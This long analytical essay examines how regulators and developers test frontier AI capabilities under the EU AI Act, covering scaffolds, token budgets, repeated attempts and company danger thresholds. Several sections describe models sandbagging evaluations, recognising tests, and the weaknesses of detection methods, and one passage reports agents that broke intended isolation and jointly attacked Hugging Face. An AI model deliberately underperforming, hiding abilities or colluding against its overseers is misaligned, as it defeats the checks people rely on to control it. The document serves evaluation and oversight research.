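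The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent and model B scores 55 per cent in a shared scaffold, but A scores 70 per cent and B scores 85 per cent when each uses its own developer's scaffold. If the test measures hacking ability, B's 85 per cent matters most for safety, because an attacker wouldn't choose the weaker scaffold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues chose a shared scaffold with only a command line, Python and a file editor. They want a scaffold that any developer could reasonably provide, that isn't built for a particular benchmark, and that doesn't greatly understate what models can do. They say it can be conservative but should not fall too far behind current practice. They suggest the regulator could supply it through Inspect, a free testing framework. Inspect's basic agent lacked a robust editing tool when they wrote, so the regulator would have had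 to add one.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how hard these conditions are to meet. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, and its products keep it available. By mid-2026, a scaffold that discarded that reasoning was arguably behind current practice, at least for OpenAI's models. A model trained differently might lose much less performance in the same scaffold.

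ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A regulator that relied on such features would have to trust the provider about part of the test set-up, and repeat the test whenever the provider changed those features.

A shared scaffold is the better starting point for the comparison in Article 3, because a leading model's score in one scaffold is a poor basis for judging a rival tested in another. But the regulator should also test at least the models near the threshold in their developers' own scaffolds. If every model gained about ten points, the ranking from the shared scaffold would be fairly reliable. If one gained 35 and the others five, the shared scaffold would have hidden a large difference in what people could do with the models, and the regulator would need to find out why.

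### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice is meant to help find dangers. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers that have signed it and whose models are already classed as posing systemic risk, so it doesn't determine how the Commission should test a model to classify it.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement in Appendix 3.2 of the Code. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include changing the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing allowed during the test, and training the model further. According to the institute, practices reported by developers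 include flexible limits on how long a model can work in hacking tests.

The matching rule means that a provider can't test only the product it plans to sell. If a criminal group could plausibly connect the model to hacking software, the evaluation has to account for that, even if the provider's own app has no such connection. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise calls for evaluating dangerous capabilities at the upper limit of a model's abilities, and lists access to external tools as one way of raising performance after training.

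The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. This keeps the requirement from going out of date, but two providers could comply using quite different scaffolds and produce scores that nobody can compare. The glossary partly addresses this by suggesting that providers can make their evaluations reproducible by securely giving the AI Office their test data, code and elicitation techniques. The office could then run one provider's scaffold on another's model.

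### Allowing for tools that arrive after release

The best scaffold on the day of the test may be out of date a few months later. Sol's score on the public games tripled without any change to its weights. Davidson and colleagues also point out that many people can afford to make such improvements, which cost very little compared with training a leading model.

They suggest a "safety buffer", which means adding protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one evaluators consider dangerous. To choose its size, an evaluator could retest models from a year ago with today's scaffolds. Suppose the danger level on a hacking benchmark is 60 per cent, and the older models gain 15 points on average and 25 at most. With a buffer of 25 points, a new model would need the extra safeguards if it scored 35 per cent or more.

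With a large buffer, some providers would pay for safeguards they didn't need, because some models that score between 35 and 60 per cent would never reach the danger level. A small buffer is enough only if past gains from better tools are a good guide to future ones, and they may not be if stronger models gain more from the same tools. The evaluator can use a smaller buffer if it repeats the tests whenever a much better scaffold appears and the provider can still restrict the model. If the weights are public, the provider can no longer do that, so the buffer has to cover improvements over the whole time that people are likely to use the model.

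## What does scalability mean, and how can it be tested?

People can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer or running more copies of it. This seems to be roughly what "scalability" means in Annex XIII.

The Act doesn't define scalability, so it could mean getting better results from more run-time compute, running many copies at once, or, as in business, serving far more customers. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, mentions "its level of autonomy and scalability" separately from the number of business and end users. This counts a little against the business meaning, which would count wide use twice.

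Before release, testers can measure the effect of run-time compute by running the same tasks with several different amounts of compute. They can also test groups of copies of the model on an isolated network. Wide deployment depends on prices, server capacity and demand, so a provider can only forecast it before the model goes on sale.

### Ten attempts instead of one

The simplest way to spend more on a model is to let it try again. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

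1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. A model that looks weak in a test with one attempt could therefore be almost certain to succeed for a user who tries ten times. This holds only if the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success.

The assumption of independence often fails because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that averages 30 per cent might always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the other seven, so ten attempts would achieve no more than one. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) therefore applies the formula to each problem separately and averages the results. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit when attempts share conditions that affect their chances of success, such as a prompt or the difficulty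 of the task.

*UpSkill* (2026) suggests a rough correction that uses the same formula as for correlated benchmarks. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, ten attempts count as fewer than two independent ones, and the 97 per cent figure falls to about 48 per cent.

Switching to another model may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests. On 44 of the chains, every model failed at the first attempt, and on 19 of those, every model failed eight times. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first went wrong at the same request in 44.6 per cent of cases. If their failures had been independent, the figure would have been 5.4 per cent.

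Attempts within a single run are even less independent, because the model can see its earlier attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tended to repeat an action they had just seen fail, so starting a new conversation may help more than trying again in the same one.

The other condition, recognising success, is easy to meet for a computer program with good tests but much harder for medical advice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave a small Llama model 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 98.44 per cent of the problems, but the standard ways of choosing among the answers, such as a majority vote, picked a correct one for at most 41.41 per cent. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 improved that figure by less than a percentage point. An intruder in a computer network usually knows when an attempt has worked,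 but a failed attempt may set off an alarm that prevents the next one.

Repeated attempts also don't help a customer who needs the model to succeed every time. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model and Sol succeeded at least once on similar shares of the tasks, 76 and 80 per cent, but Sol succeeded all eight times on 32 per cent of the tasks and Gemini on none.

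### Two open problems for $20,000, five for $220,000

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 of them, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. This largely solves the problem of recognising success, although it penalises a model that finds a good argument but can't translate it into Lean.

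Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. That is about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with roughly $10,000 per problem solved in the benchmark run.

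The repeated attempts show how misleading an average success rate can be. Astra solved one problem in six out of six attempts, another in four out of four, a third in two out of four, and two more in one out of three each. It failed all 172 attempts on the other 56 problems. Its overall success rate was therefore 14 in 192, or about 7 per cent. If Astra had had that same chance on every attempt, it would have solved about 13 of the 61 problems at least once, but it solved only five. This comparison is rough because the budgets varied between attempts, but Astra's chances clearly differed a great deal from problem to problem.

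The score also depended on the exact spending limit Epoch AI set. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. In this run, Astra also solved a third problem for $405, which the researchers later disallowed. A limit of $405 would have raised its score from two problems to three. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra had paced its work by a meter that overstated how much money was left.

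Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Those solutions didn't follow Epoch AI's protocol, so they can't be compared directly with Astra's 3 per cent. But they suggest that 3 per cent was a poor guide to how many of these problems AI could soon solve with other models or methods.

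### Success as a curve

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how success at hacking tasks rises with the number of tokens an agent may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work with the testing company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved around 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

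AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Its success rate rises 25 points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 50 per cent would take about 650 million tokens. Using more tokens keeps raising the success rate, but each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last.

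*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects. The researchers gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
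|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

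The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath results rest on only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts was good enough, so a user would need a reliable way to find that attempt. The 78.4 per cent for HealthBench is therefore probably too optimistic. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer within an attempt, success rates fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

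Newer models gained less from being restarted. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. A regulator that tested only repeated short attempts could therefore underestimate the newest models.

### When copies work together

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the copies of a model don't communicate. If no single copy can do a job, p is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of success for any number of copies, even though copies that share what they learn may still be able to do it.

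Something like this happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that communicated were a small minority.

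The agents divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information.

METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it admits that these agents are often unreliable. Its data also missed a small part of the activity. Nobody ran the same evaluation with 70 agents in contact, so the incident can't show how much the number of agents mattered.

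The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises a brief by 40 independent experts on the incident. They attribute the incident to a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and they warn that stopping it doesn't mean people can reliably control more capable agents. They also think the governance challenge is shifting from models to agents. This is a problem for the AI Act, which classifies models, because testing one copy at a time would miss what copies can do together.

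A controlled test could give the same job to one copy of the model, ten copies and a hundred, always with the same total budget and on an isolated network. Only half the groups would be able to communicate. If those groups did better, the difference would measure the gain from cooperation, separately from the gain from more attempts.

### What a threshold should say about the budget

The model in AISI's example would score below a 20 per cent threshold with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one. A score is therefore incomplete unless the budget is reported with it. A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

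The token budget affects time horizons even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' 80 per cent success horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a small budget hid part of their lead over older ones.

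AISI nevertheless keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its regular comparisons, because without it models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. The limit is sensible for following a trend with the tasks available, but it makes the results a poor measure of danger. For the comparison in Article 3, a regulator could test the new model and the current leading models at the same series of token budgets and check whether the gap between them grows as the budget increases.

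For a threshold tied to a particular harm, the budget should reflect what an attacker could afford. AISI's hacking runs, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 a run, a 30 per cent success rate means about $33 per success. Many people could afford that, and more could if tokens were cheaper. In AISI's example, if the price of tokens fell to a tenth, an attacker could double the number of tokens 3.3 more times for the same money, which would raise the success rate by about 18 percentage points without any change to the model.

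It is less clear that the price of finishing a task is falling. AISI expects tokens to get cheaper, but Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's. A model with more expensive tokens can still finish a task for less money, and Astra solved two Erdős problems on a budget with which Sol solved none. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, but found no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

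The tasks people give to agents are getting longer, and longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that the number of tokens needed rises with the time a human would take to do the task, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A task forty times as long would need 13 to 40 times as many tokens. Total spending on AI use could therefore rise even as the cost of any particular task falls.

The most useful price for a regulator is the cost per success on a fixed set of tasks, or the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget per attempt grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as agents use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The minimum cost is a reasonable estimate of what a competent attacker would pay. By measuring it each year, a regulator could see when a task that once cost $10,000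 had fallen to $100, even if models' scores at a fixed token budget had barely changed.

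## What if the developer or the model scores low on purpose?

A larger budget reveals more of a model's ability only if neither the developer nor the model is holding back. Developers normally want high scores because they advertise with them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's higher result on ARC-AGI-3. But once a score can bring legal duties, a lower one may save money, because a provider that stays out of the systemic-risk class avoids the cost of assessing and reducing those risks. Developers' own capability thresholds create a similar incentive, since a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can let a company release its model sooner.

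The largest developers may gain little from scoring low on purpose, because their training compute presumably exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and above that threshold the Act presumes high-impact capabilities regardless of scores. But a provider can contest the presumption, and poor benchmark results would be obvious evidence to submit. A provider below the threshold has more to gain from low scores, since test results may be the Commission's main reason for designating its model.

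Sandbagging is deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A developer can make a model do this, or the model can do it without the developer's knowledge.

### When does a low score show inability?

A low score is good evidence that a model can't do a task only if the model tried to do it. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* makes trying part of its definition of a capability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. The full definition requires some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt, in which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. This wording avoids assuming that models have intentions.

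One proposed test checks whether a model is trying to answer correctly. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model told to answer 57 to everything fails this test, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add. Evaluators would discard the answers on which the model wasn't trying and judge its ability by the rest, with less confidence if few remain.

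On this account, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests through safety training can usually still fulfil them but tries less often. The released version of gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on some biology questions because it declined to answer them. Deliberately wrong answers also count as non-attempts, so a score that includes them understates what the model can do.

The test for trying works less well on deliberate errors. Suppose a model always gave the correct sum plus one. Its answers would change with the numbers and stay the same when the wording changed, so it could pass for a model that was trying to add but was bad at it. An evaluator might notice that "the sum plus one" predicts the answers better than "the sum", but a less regular pattern would be hard to distinguish from weak arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't always show whether a model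 is trying, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

The account also fits the first legal route in Article 51, which depends on whether a model has the capabilities, and a model that hides an ability still has it. A provider that arranges a low score therefore doesn't remove its model from the class, but does make the classification much harder to enforce.

### What developers could do, and the proposed answers

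In their proposal for a basket of benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a provider might get a low score on purpose. In "strategic underperformance", the provider makes the model itself do worse, either on everything or on one benchmark. In "strategic underelicitation", the provider doesn't change the model but also doesn't bring out its full ability in the test.

Making a model worse at everything is arguably not gaming the tests, because the model that reaches the market is less capable too. The problem arises if the model does worse only on the tests, or if someone can easily restore the lost capabilities afterwards.

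Their main answer to both is reputation. Customers will read a low score as a sign of a poor model, so the provider will lose sales. This is convincing for a company that competes to have the best model, but much less so for one that competes on price. A company that offers cheap invoice processing may lose few customers over a weak result in graduate-level science, and it could easily save more on legal duties than it loses in sales.

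Near the threshold, the loss of reputation would also be tiny, because hardly any customer would notice the lower score. In the worked example, the threshold was 0.99. A model with a score of 1.02 would fall below it by missing two more of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond, which is about one percentage point.

Concern for its reputation is more likely to deter a provider from submitting deliberately low scores when others also test the model. Customers try models on their own work, and organisations like Epoch AI publish independent results. A provider would have trouble explaining why its model did well in those tests but poorly in the results it sent to the AI Office. The AI Office could make the comparison easier by asking for every benchmark result that the provider has shown to customers or investors.

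Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid providers to train on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. They suggest the authority could keep hidden test sets to look for sandbagging. If a model did much worse on the public questions than on equally hard hidden ones, the provider might have trained it to fail the public ones. But with 198 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. The check could therefore catch a provider that lowered its score by a wide margin, but not one that needed to lower it by only a point. It would help to test every model slightly below the threshold further, because a provider would then have to lower its score much more to avoid scrutiny.

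Another statistical check comes from psychologists who look for patients faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance. Someone who scores well below chance must know some of the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this check on three small models, telling each to underperform on 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects. Chance on MMLU-Pro is 10 per cent.

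The check failed in all 12 cases, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, answered E or F 58 per cent of the time, regardless of which answer was right. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, one model scored as low as 2.4 per cent, so it could avoid right answers. This was a pilot by a single researcher, and larger models may behave differently. A more basic difficulty for a regulator is that a model can avoid classification without scoring below chance. In the JRC's tiered procedure, a score of 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro would be low enough.

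Whistleblowers can report things that no statistic would show, such as an instruction to stop improving a scaffold. But perhaps only two or three people would know, and a developer could easily pass off a deliberately bad test as a mistake. In the JRC example, DeepSeek-R1 scored very low because the token limit was unsuitable, though nobody had chosen it to lower the score.

The last answer doesn't require anyone to prove intent. If the regulator gets substantially better results than the provider using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's score prevails. This works well against a provider that misreports its results, but not against one that openly describes a weak method, because the regulator would repeat the weak test. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the procedure for question-and-answer benchmarks in detail and think this problem is unlikely there, but they think a weak method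 is easier to use with agents, whose results depend heavily on the scaffold. A repeat test also doesn't help if the model has been trained to do badly, because the regulator would get the same low score.

### Can models hold back by themselves?

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model could evade capability thresholds, such as those in the EU AI Act, by suppressing its abilities. Most of the evidence that models can suppress their abilities comes from experiments in which researchers told or trained them to.

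*Propensities Please* (2026) told a model that its goal was to help as many users as possible, that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that prevented this, and that it should therefore secretly underperform on such tests. The model then received data-analysis questions, either on their own or with a note that one more correct answer would trigger the removal of some of its abilities. The questions without the note serve as a baseline, because sandbagging can be measured only against what the model can do, which testers may not know.

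*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues had already shown that leading models can underperform when a prompt makes them believe that high ability will bring consequences such as shutdown. Crossing a legal threshold is a similar consequence. But in both experiments the prompt supplied the motive, so neither shows that a model would score low on purpose on its own initiative.

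Holding back may be harder on some tasks than on others. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* also found that models underperformed more when researchers made them more aware of being tested. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform but then produced correct code. If this holds for newer models, programming tests would be harder to score low on deliberately than quizzes, but a regulator couldn't use them to measure a model's knowledge of biology.

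A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether somebody needed the output or was only scoring it. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

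These figures probably overstate how often models recognise a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. But the figures could be too low if a model concealed that it had recognised a test, which Li and colleagues could not check. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a provider's ordinary traffic.

Other researchers count how often models say in their written reasoning that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI also found a rise, from 2 to 20.6 per cent, during one experimental training run. The set-ups differ too much to compare the percentages. These counts also miss models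 that recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test might score low on purpose, but it might also try harder, or cheat, as METR's agents sometimes did. Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise tests, and they list as an open problem whether models act on that recognition unprompted.

### How often does detection fail?

The testers did badly in the most realistic trial so far. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models: two underperformed on purpose in some tests, and three were honest. The other team had to find out which were which.

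The testers first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Declaring all five honest would have got three right. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, and coin tosses would do as badly as the first attempt about 19 per cent of the time. But the false accusations matter because a regulator would have to defend each one against the provider.

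Probes did better than reading the answers, but they also gave false alarms. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), research from this year found that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

Training sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a question from the test always restored their full performance. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so it was poor at telling the two groups apart.

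A regulator may not need to tell them apart to classify a model. It could train every model in this way and use the higher score, without accusing anyone. One example can hardly teach a model graduate-level science, and Harding and Sharadin argue that an ability that appears after very little training was probably there already. The reference model would need the same training, because it can also raise the scores of models that weren't scoring low on purpose.

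This remedy has been tested only under fairly easy conditions. The example had to come from the test in question, since training on other tests didn't work. Both sandbaggers were versions of the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which came to sandbag for reasons of their own might be harder to restore. On the other hand, they trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models produced no written reasoning that would reveal the sandbagging. They thought basic monitoring would probably catch the models of the time.

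Performance in ordinary use may offer another check. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* lists lower scores on benchmarks than on real-world tasks as a warning sign. This pattern would stand out because models usually do worse at real work than benchmarks suggest, but it would be visible only after release.

### What independence and access would add

Training a model on a correct answer requires its weights, or at least a service that lets outsiders train it. Someone who can only send questions and read replies can't train the model or use probes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing with such limited access to biology without a microscope.

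Access to a model is of limited use if the evaluator has a reason not to test it thoroughly. An evaluator that depends on a provider for its next contract may stop trying new prompts once the score is low enough to suit the provider. The AI Office is therefore developing a scoring system for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, says evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to evaluate models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft in July, and the office says its views may still change.

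The office is also considering "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks whether this access should include training data, records of internal use and advance notice of new training methods. Training records could reveal that a provider had taught its model to fail a benchmark, which repeating the test would not reveal. Evaluators working alongside staff might also hear about a deliberately weak test without waiting for a whistleblower.

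Open questions include how long evaluators should stay and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their findings. The workshop may also consider rotating individual evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods, since people who spend months inside a company can lose some of their independence.

All this work concerns models that already count as having systemic risk. A provider that kept its model out of that class with a low score would have no duty to invite these evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop, the requirements discussed there also don't cover experts whom the Commission appoints itself.

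The Commission may be able to detect a deliberately low score by having the model tested. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Unlike the power to investigate systemic risks, this power isn't limited to models already classified as having systemic risk. A provider that relied on a low score when it should have notified the Commission would arguably be in breach, so the office could test the model itself, though it would first need some reason to suspect the score.

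## How do developers and public institutes decide that a dangerous capability is present?

Testers who are confident that a model did its best still have to decide what its score means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got 56 per cent of a set of virology questions right, while a group of 36 experts had averaged 22 per cent. Outscoring the experts doesn't establish that Astra could help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers have to decide from results like this whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one commits them to further safeguards, a principle that Anthropic calls "if-then".

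### From a feared harm to a judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it could plausibly lead to such harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be new, meaning that people couldn't cause it as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three fields currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

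In biology, one feared harm is an attack with a known pathogen by people who currently lack the skill to produce it, which is why OpenAI's High threshold is about help for novices. Testing this directly would mean helping novices make a weapon, so OpenAI has to guess where they would get stuck. It thinks one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge gained from practice and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore asks the model questions about both, and gives each test an "indicative threshold", often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

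The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, without using a formula to combine the results. It then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's top management can accept or reject.

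Every step in this chain can introduce an error. If the hardest part of making a weapon is getting the materials, good advice about laboratory work may not help much. Written questions may be a poor measure of tacit knowledge, which is by definition hard to write down. An expert's score is a convenient threshold, but a model doesn't necessarily become dangerous at that score.

The policies also leave the choice of tests open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A developer that names its tests in advance can't switch tests to avoid finding that a model has passed a threshold, but it may be stuck with tests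 that no longer measure anything. OpenAI has already retired the two hacking tests it used for its High threshold because models had saturated them.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

The easiest way to show that a model is safe is to test it on a task that is easier than causing the harm. If an attacker would need to repair failed laboratory procedures, and the model can't repair even simple ones, then it can't help that attacker much. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because the attacker would still have to complete all the other steps needed to cause the harm.

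Suppose testers have 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. All 20 pass the test, and so do 40 of the 80 harmless ones. Every model that fails is therefore harmless, but only a third of those that pass are dangerous. If 76 of the harmless models pass, as might happen on a nearly saturated test, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 21 per cent, barely higher than the 20 per cent before testing.

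Failure is reassuring only if the tests bring out what the model can do. If poor testing makes two of the 20 dangerous models fail, then about 5 per cent of the models that fail are dangerous (two out of 42). Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it found some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. OpenAI now aims to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, in the best scaffold available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Failure would also be less reassuring if a model underperformed deliberately, and OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to do this secretly.

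Refusals can also change the result. Astra scored 63 per cent on a set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge in biology, below the indicative threshold of 80 per cent. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which added 16 correct answers and raised the score to 90 per cent. If OpenAI had instead left those 16 questions out, as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio does in its own tests, Astra would have scored 86 per cent (38 out of 44), which is also above the threshold.

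Once a model passes the easier tests, developers can no longer use them to rule out a dangerous capability, but passing does not show that the model has it. The developer can then assume the capability is present or look for a test close enough to the actual harm to demonstrate the capability.

### How the companies' thresholds compare

The table summarises OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about.

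| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle of a threat without people | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human guidance | Fully automates AI research |
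| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2: can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | None | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover broadly the same three fields, plus harmful manipulation.

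OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High capability threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. Anthropic has a further threshold for models that could plausibly commit serious sabotage because people rely on them so heavily and give them so much access. A model could cross this threshold because a company started using it differently, even if its abilities hadn't changed.

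These are all company policies, separate from the legal test in the AI Act. OpenAI deals with systemic risk in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Some thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures CB-2 against the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases in capability from going unnoticed. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this risk when they compared gpt-oss with other open models.

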